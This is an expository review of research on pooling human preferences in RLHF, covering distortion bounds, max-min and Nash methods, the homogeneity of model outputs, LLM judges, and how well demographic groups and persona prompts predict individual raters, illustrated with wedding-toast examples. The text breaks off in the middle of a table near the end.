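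Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling preferences still ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Roughly, this means that no answer can be more divisive than another, which is unlikely to be true of comic wedding toasts. The researchers also prove that without some such assumption, no method can always recover the right order from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

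A chatbot for college applicants might have users who mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so training would make the chatbot mention the grants less. This would be slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students would lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, using a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on both sets of votes, without labels to distinguish them, did so 25.1% of the time. The missing label was which question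 raters had answered rather than who they were, but its absence affects training in the same way.

A pooled model can still learn that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One such model estimated that the answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the mixed data, compared with 77% and 89% when it was trained on each set alone. But a wide spread could come from two groups that disagree or from individuals who are undecided, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

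### What Arrow's theorem adds

Gârbacea supports the case against pooling with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing one person's preferences from always deciding the result, and ranking any two options only by how people rank those two. The sincere draft's win violates the last condition because it depends on the rhyming draft.

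Gârbacea acknowledges that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF. Arrow's voters rank every option on a fixed list, whereas a reward model learns continuous scores from choices that are partly random. How often people choose an answer also gives some indication of how strongly they prefer it, which Arrow's rules can't take into account. Gârbacea takes from the theorem only the general idea that every way of combining preferences favours some values over others.

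That idea is right, but a developer can't use it to work out how much anyone loses. It would be just as true if users' tastes barely differed and any reasonable rule would satisfy them all.

### What one model costs each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on the pooled reward with the model that would suit a given group best, and proves that the pooled model falls short for that group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences differ more from other people's and as a larger share of the data comes from those other people.

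The proof describes answers by a bounded set of features and assumes that the group differs from some other group more than anyone else does. With only two groups, this just requires that they differ. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it only rules out giving every group its ideal model at once, which is unsurprising when groups want different things. The guaranteed shortfall can also be very small.

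One remedy first infers the groups, using an algorithm that alternates between guessing which group each judgement came from and fitting a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off, an approach known as max-min.

The table applies this to the two-draft example. It sets the value of each user's less-liked draft to 0.

| What the model writes | A's supporters (60%) | B's supporters (40%) | Average |
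|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone, the pooled winner | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B for everyone | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| A two-thirds of the time, B otherwise (max-min) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Each user's favourite | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Max-min treats the camps equally by giving many people the draft they don't want. It also ignores group size, so the result would be the same if B's supporters were 4% of users. And it depends on where each person's zero point is set, because choices show how much more someone likes B than A, not how happy they would be with either. The developer therefore has to assume something about who is worst off.

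Max-min works better when the groups' wishes are compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, where a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length, even though a review can be both short and positive.

The last row of the table shows the benefit of personalisation. The best single draft gives users an average of 1.6, while giving each user their favourite draft raises the average to 2.8. Combining the votes differently cannot close that gap, because it comes from giving everyone the same draft.

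### How bad the pooled choice can be

The pooled score also leads to the wrong choice of single draft. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss by "distortion", the average utility of the best single model divided by that of the model the method produces. In the example, distortion is 1.6 / 1.2, or 1.33. The paper looks for the highest distortion possible in any population.

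They assume that each person votes by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, which run from 0 to 1. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably votes follow those utilities. If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Rescaling the two-draft example to fit these assumptions gives a β of 4, for which the limit is about 2.07. So there are populations in which any method might deliver less than half of the available average utility, even with unlimited votes.

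Suppose the chatbot can write toasts in many styles. For 17% of users, a rhyming toast is worth 1 and every other style is worth 0. For the other 83%, a rhyming toast is worth 0 and every other style is worth 0.1. Rhyming toasts therefore have about twice the average utility of any other style. But with β at 4, the minority almost always votes for rhyme, while the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. These votes cancel out, and every comparison between two styles splits 50–50. If the votes are anonymous, the developer can only guess which style has the highest average utility.

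Linking each person's votes would solve this, because the same 17% would choose rhyme almost every time and the pattern would be obvious after a few votes each. Gölz and colleagues note that a method could use such correlations within a person's choices, but standard training doesn't, so the limit still applies to it. Even a developer who plans to give everyone the same answer may therefore need individual-level data that shows which votes came from the same person.

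Gölz and colleagues also compare existing methods and find that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. The exponential growth result relies on people mostly comparing answers that the starting model rarely gives. If the compared answers come from the starting model itself, as in the usual procedure, nobody yet knows how large the distortion can get.

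These are worst cases, so a method with a better guarantee doesn't always choose a better answer. Nash learning would also choose A in the two-draft example, because A wins the vote.

Aouad and colleagues propose a simpler fix, which changes the training loss to count only which answer the majority prefers, not how large the majority is. They prove that this ranks answers correctly by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for every user who likes a draft much more than average, another likes it much less. In tests on simulated users, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and it compared well with methods that track individuals. But the two groups of toast users aren't symmetric, and the method would still pick A.

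### When the prompt reveals who is asking

All these results hold the prompt fixed, but real users write their own, and a pooled model can use the clues in their wording.

Imperfect clues can help a lot. If the wording of the request pointed to the right camp 80% of the time, the pooled model would write A after one kind of wording and B after the other, and average utility would rise from 1.2 to 2.24, out of a possible 2.8. This works only if the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts or share the tastes of those who did. Paid annotators who judge other people's requests vote according to their own tastes, while the wording reflects the tastes of whoever wrote the request.

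In the closest experiment, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*) took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and turned each person's ratings into one simulated vote. Their method learned which mix of coffees to serve to people in overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and whether they worked from home. For each group, they compared the average rating of the coffees served with the average rating of the group's best single mix.

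For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning on the pooled votes, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random. Pooled training therefore served that group worse than random choice did, and knowing people's groups was only slightly better than random. The researchers chose the groups after seeing some of the data, which may make their method look better than it is.

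Brodkey and colleagues prove that context can't improve the worst-case guarantee if it is unrelated to people's tastes. They gave their method each person's groups, so their experiment doesn't show how much a prompt alone reveals about the person. A prompt may not reveal much, since even a language model given whole conversations couldn't get far past 66% accuracy in Prolific's study, though noise might also explain that result.

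### Giving the whole range in one answer

Another way to avoid choosing between camps is to give users every reasonable view, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single model to do this. They start with a dataset of social situations, each with at least five distinct reference viewpoints. The model writes a list of viewpoints and a summary, and a second model matches the list to the reference viewpoints one to one. The reward increases with the share of reference viewpoints covered, and includes a bonus for viewpoints that don't repeat each other and a smaller bonus for correct formatting.

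After training, a small model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 46.7 on an automatic test of how well its answers covered the reference viewpoints, compared with 27.2 when it was simply told to give several perspectives. However, the test situations came from the same dataset as the training ones, and a machine wrote the reference viewpoints before people reviewed them. The score also does not measure whether readers found the answers more useful.

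An answer that sets out the case for each choice is useful for a contested question, such as whether to invite an estranged father to the wedding. But the best man can give only one toast, and a draft that tries to be comic, sincere and rhyming at once may suit nobody.

The chatbot could instead write several toasts and let him choose. If there were only two styles, every user would get their favourite, though they would have to read both. But toasts also differ in length, formality, rudeness and whom they mention. Ten such choices with two options each make 1,024 possible drafts, so the chatbot still has to guess which few to show him.

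### What pooling does not explain

Some failures on subjective tasks have causes other than pooling. For example, conventional reward models scored near chance on ByteDance's creative-writing test, even though trained readers largely agreed.

Reward models can also misjudge how divided a population is. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The gap was smaller on the kinds of data the model had been trained on (0.84 and 0.69), and with so few examples it could be due to chance.

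Padmakumar and colleagues improved the reward model without using any information about individuals. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when those judgements agreed. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63. More human votes on each pair might work better than the language model's judgements, and they wouldn't have to come from people who voted more than once.

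Pooling also doesn't reduce predictive accuracy when nothing is known about the user. In the two-draft example, 53.6% of new users would vote for A, as the pooled score predicts, and no forecast can do better without information about the individual. Li and colleagues apply this in their personalised system, which uses a generic profile for users it hasn't seen before. In PRISM-X, pooled training on a varied crowd also came close to personalised models. The developer still has to decide how to use the forecast, because more new users would choose A even though B has the higher average utility.

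## Why models give similar answers, and what that hides about preferences

In the two-draft example, every user could choose between a comic toast and a sincere one. In practice, a language model writes the drafts that people judge. If it writes four comic toasts, a bride who wants a sincere one can only pick the draft she minds least, and the developer records a vote for comedy. Asking more brides, or asking the same bride sixty times, doesn't help if every draft is comic.

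The Bradley–Terry formula makes the problem precise. Suppose a rater's score for a draft is w × s, where s is how sincere the draft is and w is how much the rater values sincerity. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w × (s_A − s_B))

If the two drafts are equally sincere, the probability is 50% whatever w is, so the vote carries no information about w. A developer could not learn whether anyone wants a sincere toast from such votes, however many they collected.

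### Why running the model again doesn't help much

Developers usually get several drafts by running a model repeatedly on the same prompt. The drafts differ because the model sometimes picks a less likely next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it does. But the model writes each draft independently. If it writes a sincere toast 4% of the time, the chance that four drafts include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The developer would need 23 drafts to raise that chance to 60%.

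Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, found a much more efficient way to get from 15% to 60%. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied which values appear in models' answers to everyday requests. It used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

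### What 15,000 people chose

The researchers wrote 60 prompts, including a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. For each prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, wrote short answers that reflected different values. The researchers picked three by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. They added a fourth, Llama's default answer when asked only to be brief.

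The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from the four answers. For each dimension, a choice counted as 1 if the answer was secular-rational (or self-expressive), 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional (or survival-oriented). A person's score on each dimension was the average of these numbers. In every country, most scores were near the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The countries hardly differed on these everyday prompts.

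Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels for the survey answers 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational and self-expressive side.

The study's headline result is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers calculated this by counting the people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension.

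The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. A small Llama model's English introduction to an essay about Wikipedia praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi introduction mentioned that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

### How much the 41% shows

The 41% figure probably overstates how far the models are from what people want. The human scores leave out every choice of the default answer, which people chose 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so many menus had two answers at that end and only one at the other. But this also removes many of the cases in which someone was happy with what a model already writes. When the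 researchers put those choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people still scored on the survival side.

Each person's score also rests on very few choices. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about 14 of them concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if they were evenly split. Once the default choices were removed, the average American had fewer than three choices left per dimension. If everyone had three choices per dimension and picked at random among the three answers, about 55% of people would still land in one of the four combinations of values, and the rest would be exactly in the middle on at least one dimension. The spread in the human scores is therefore weak evidence that people differ in stable ways. A model's score averages over every prompt on a dimension, so it varies less by chance, and this makes the models look more alike than the people.

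When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's score. People chose something other than the default in 39% of cases in the US and 65% in India, so there was demand for alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that people may not have been judging by values at all, so some of that demand may have been for other qualities.

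### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask the model once for four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the request named neither. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect on the range of values covered, because more random wording doesn't reliably produce different values.

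They also tested whether a model could learn more from the varied answers. They took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: answers from running Llama repeatedly, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from asking Llama for four different ones at once. GPT-4o then picked the answer in each group that best expressed a given value, imitating a user who always wants, for example, traditional answers.

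The researchers tried four ways of adapting two Llama models to these choices: putting ten examples in the prompt, training the model to imitate the winning answers, DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning in which GPT-4o compared the model's new answers with the candidates.

With the first two sets of candidates, the trained models beat their starting versions only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The ten examples in the prompt also worked better when they came from the varied set. Asking one model for varied answers was more useful than collecting independent answers from 21 models.

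GPT-4o both chose the winners and graded the trained models. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the comparison between the three sets unfair, because GPT-4o graded all of them. But a win means that a model moved towards what GPT-4o labels as traditional values, and its labels matched hand labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment also simulates a user who wants the same value in every answer, whether about grief or travel, and nobody asked real users whether they liked the results.

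Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each conversation, annotators first chose among four answers, three deliberately varied and one default. They explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

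The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so researchers can estimate how much each person values different qualities. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The varied answers cost little more to generate than default ones.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models from different companies often fails to produce varied answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and they reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

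The comparison used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

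Some answers even shared wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also studied how well models judge such answers. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs, giving 31,250 judgements in total. The researchers compared people's average verdicts with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models for which the score was how predictable each answer was to the model. The scores matched the average verdicts less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar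 quality. Jiang and colleagues call the drop for disputed answers substantial, but they measured it with correlations, which don't show how many more verdicts the models got wrong.

Correlations would fall on these answers even if the models judged them as well as any others. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's average rating plus an unrelated error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and the errors have one of e, the correlation between scores and ratings is:

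s / √(s² + e²)

With s at 2 and e at 1, the correlation is 0.89. If we keep only answers of similar quality, so that s falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.45 even though the errors are the same size. The same problem arises with disputed answers, because when raters split evenly over a pair, their average preference is close to zero, and a subset of such pairs has little variation to predict.

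The more important concern is training. If people like two toasts equally, a reward model should give them equal scores. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models often don't, so training pushes the language model towards one toast even though people like the other just as much.

### The reanalysis

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three of these results, partly using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models.

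They first had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the metaphor in each of the 2,150 answers about time. A river appeared in 90% of them, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river, although some offered several metaphors at once. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because it had the highest similarity between answers from the same model of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

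Even with this correction, similar answers are still a problem for anyone collecting preferences. If 90% of answers mention a river, four answers drawn at random will all mention one about 66% of the time. In those cases, a rater who finds rivers overused can't show it by voting.

The second dispute is about what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is typically about 0.11. But answers to the same request, such as two toasts to the same groom, share a topic and so resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original experiments. The models repeat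 themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

A similar problem affects the evidence that models are interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be 1 if every model wrote in its own way and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, so the observed number is closer to what distinct models would produce.

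Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a group of people might do it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid participants but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The third dispute is about how to make answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a way of choosing words that its inventors say increases variety, and found that answers remained similar. They concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They tested five new wordings of the request, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. Answers became more varied by most of their embedding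 measures. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that Claude could classify to about 35%.

But those wordings may not have produced many new ideas. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that Claude couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were good. Zhang and colleagues' result is better evidence that prompting works. Their method also has the model write four answers together, so it can avoid repeating itself, whereas a model told to avoid clichés can produce the same unusual metaphor every time.

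The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It now describes the two clusters as "visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot of the answers, and says the comparison with unrelated requests only gives a sense of the similarity scale. It also calls decoding methods such as min-p an important part of the solution, alongside changes to training.

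Jiang and colleagues leave open why models converge. The cause could be shared training data or training on text that other models wrote. Preference training probably also contributes. Experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues cite found that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied than imitation training does. In the two-draft example, training turned a 54 to 46 vote into a model that wrote the comic toast about 81% of the time. If the developer uses that model to write the drafts for the next round of votes, more than 40% of sets of four drafts will contain no sincere toast.

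### Models as judges of taste

Developers also save money by using language models instead of people to judge answers. If the judges favor the same narrow range of answers as the models that write them, generating varied candidates won't help much.

*Beyond Correctness* tested 14 language models as judges on the same 1,800 pairs of creative texts as the reward models. The language models matched the human verdict 53.9% of the time on average, slightly more often than conventional reward models (52.7%). The best judge on the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

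The 81.8% on the English pairs came from a single reward model. Two others that also write out their reasoning reached only 57% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high score. The average for conventional reward models may be wrong, because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of them would raise the average only to 53.5%.

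The judges' mistakes also seem to overlap. On pairs of English play and film scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, some as low as 17%. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs, so one judge's low score could be chance. But judges from several companies mostly disagreed with the trained readers on this same small set, which suggests that their judgments of scripts differ from the readers' in similar ways. A panel of several models wouldn't correct an error that most of them make.

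Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, looked for such shared leanings in simpler choices. They gave five models pairs of numbers, first names or fictional cities and asked which item in each pair the model preferred. Each model judged 200 pairs of each kind in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 choices per kind.

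All five models favoured larger numbers, picking them 70% to 79% of the time. They also favoured names more common among babies born in 2020 and tended to reject those more common in 1960. Four of the five preferred names that began with a vowel, choosing them about 75% of the time. The title refers to a smaller preference for soft, rounded sounds, like those in "bouba", over sharp ones, like those in "kiki".

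Small changes to the question shifted these choices. When asked which name they would "put first", the models mostly gave the one that came first in the alphabet, which is understandable. Other effects are harder to explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name it saw first 82% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the first option more when given a command than when asked a question.

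The way a model writes a list can also affect its later choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the fictional cities in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When it later compared the cities, it consistently favoured some themes, such as mythology and places from the video game The Sims 4, over others, such as medieval trades.

Blumer and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models on items of a word or two, so we can't assume that the same leanings affect how a larger model judges a toast. They also didn't ask people to make the same choices, and parents today may well dislike names from 1960, which the models tended not to choose. But if a developer used these models to choose between baby names for thousands of families, much of what looked like the families' taste would come from the models and the wording of the question.

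### What better design can do, and what needs more data

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to compare 60 pairs of toasts each, and the model writes a sincere toast 4% of the time. A comparison is informative about sincerity only if one toast is sincere and the other isn't, which happens in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 7.7%, of pairs. Each person would make fewer than five such comparisons on average. If every pair contained one sincere toast and one comic one, each person would make 60. Getting 60 from the model's default toasts would take about 780 comparisons per person, or 780,000 in total.

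For a rare quality like this, changing the drafts costs far less than buying more ratings, so the developer should do it first. It may also change how the developer interprets earlier failures. If a reward model can't learn what the bride likes from default drafts, her taste might be unstable, or she may never have seen the toast she wanted.

Even with better drafts, a developer needs several judgements from the same person, because one vote for a sincere toast could reflect a passing mood. Very different drafts can also mislead. Someone forced to choose between a sermon and a roast may seem to have strong views about religion at weddings, yet be happy with any toast a chatbot would normally write. The developer therefore needs some pairs that differ sharply and some that resemble the choices users face.

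Someone also has to decide how the drafts should differ. A request for diverse values might produce religious and secular toasts that are all the same length and end with a line about love. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe the answer they wanted when none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own ideal answers to four further prompts. Describing or writing an answer takes more effort than picking a favourite, but it lets people ask for something neither the model nor the researchers had thought of.

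## What group membership can and cannot predict

The third premise of the argument for individual-level data is that labels such as age, country and religion miss too much of how people differ. Following individuals is expensive, and a developer could spend less by recording these labels for each rater, learning what each group tends to like, and giving the bride whatever women of thirty usually prefer.

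Research on this premise seems contradictory because it covers two separate questions: how well a model suits a group on average, and how well a group label predicts what one member will choose.

### Whose opinions models reflect

Researchers first studied groups with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and is higher when a model's answers are closer to the group's on the answer scale. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model scores higher for "a fair amount" than for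 "not at all".

All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained only on internet text were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier people. All nine models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

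The liberal lean was smaller than the general loss of fit. One of OpenAI's feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for fit with liberals and 0.66 for fit with very conservative people. OpenAI's davinci model, which had no such training, scored 0.77 for both. The feedback-trained model therefore matched even liberals less well. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas liberals disagree with one another.

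Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same for countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions and one of Anthropic's models. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian didn't make the answers closest to those of Russians.

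Later reviews describe a similar pattern. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that models can come close to a population's average answers while missing much of the variation within it and how that variation relates to demographics. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that models' answers are less diverse than people's, especially after instruction training. Both reviews draw on studies of older models, mostly with questions about politics and morals, so they are weak evidence about taste in wedding toasts.

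In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested newer models on judgements closer to taste. They asked 23 open-weight models to rate Reddit comments for offensiveness, work emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy. They used a score much like Santurkar and colleagues' to compare the models' ratings with those of 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

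With no information about the rater, the models matched white and college-educated people best, and men and women about equally well. For instruction-trained models, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of a model's probability by one step on the five-point scale. Part of the gap probably comes from sparse data, since each text had only about six ratings and a group might have had just one or two. When the researchers matched the number of annotators, the gaps shrank, but instruction-trained models were still closest to white annotators.

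### Telling a model whose view to take

If a model's default answers suit some groups better than others, a developer can try persona prompting, which is telling the model to answer as, or for, a person with a given description. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Even with the best of three wordings for each question, most models moved only modestly closer to the groups' answers, and the models still matched some groups better than others. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from later studies and reports that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

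Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers most similar to that country's overall, but its answers to individual questions could still be far off. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. It chose "morally acceptable" for the Russian only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians do, so its answers understated how divided Russians are on the question.

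Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call this loss of variety "flattening" in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Their studies had 3,200 participants and covered 16 demographic identities and four models. They found that the models flattened groups and also misportrayed them, giving a false picture of what members think. They argue that both problems result from how models are trained, so newer models trained the same way should have them too. They also warn that identity prompts can encourage people to treat an identity as though it determined someone's views.

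Persona prompts can even make a model match the group they name less closely. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-trained models to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.074. When the prompt specified a Black woman, the match with Black women fell by 0.087. The next table shows part of the reason, using a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

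| Group named in the prompt | Group's average rating compared with all annotators | Change in the models' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models shifted in the right direction for Black annotators but overshot by about half. For women, they produced a difference that barely exists among human raters. The prompts for white people and men lowered ratings slightly, although Occhipinti and colleagues say that the profiles raised ratings whichever group they named. The models' ratings seem to reflect some real group differences but exaggerate them.

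On politeness, the prompts mostly helped because the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 versus 0.58), and most prompts happened to raise their ratings. The improvement did not come from understanding the groups, since the prompt for Asian annotators also raised the ratings, even though Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than other people did.

Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training is the cause, because versions of the same models without it moved closer to every racial and gender group when given a profile. Those versions also matched the annotators less well to begin with, so they had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for the strongest current models.

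### A ten-point gap that explains 1%

Even perfectly accurate group averages could predict individual members' choices poorly. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer the comic toast to the sincere one. Half of the whole population then prefers the comic toast, so the variance of individual choices is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025 / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance in choices.

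A survey of 1,000 people from each group would easily detect the ten-point difference, because the standard error of that difference would be about two points. But a developer who gave each group its more popular toast would satisfy 55 people in 100, compared with 50 if everyone got the same toast.

| Choose A in group 1 | Choose A in group 2 | Variance the label explains | Correct guesses without the label | Correct guesses with it |
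|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1% | 50% | 55% |
| 65% | 55% | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 80% |

In the second row, the groups still differ by ten points, but knowing a person's group doesn't help guess their choice, because most people in both groups choose A. A study that only counts correct guesses could miss this difference. The same arithmetic explains how Prolific could find that demographics predict very little about a rater even though some models rank differently in the US and the UK.

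Small differences can also add up. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's judgements of what is reasonable, a common legal standard. The models rarely aligned strongly with a particular group on any single question, but over 25 questions, small shifts in the same direction added up, so the models matched some groups more closely than others.

### How well labels predict one person's judgements

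*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten datasets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, irony and politeness. It used a regression to separate the effect of the text from the effect of what was known about the rater. In most of the datasets, the information about raters explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements.

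| What people judged | Variance explained by information about the rater |
|---|---|
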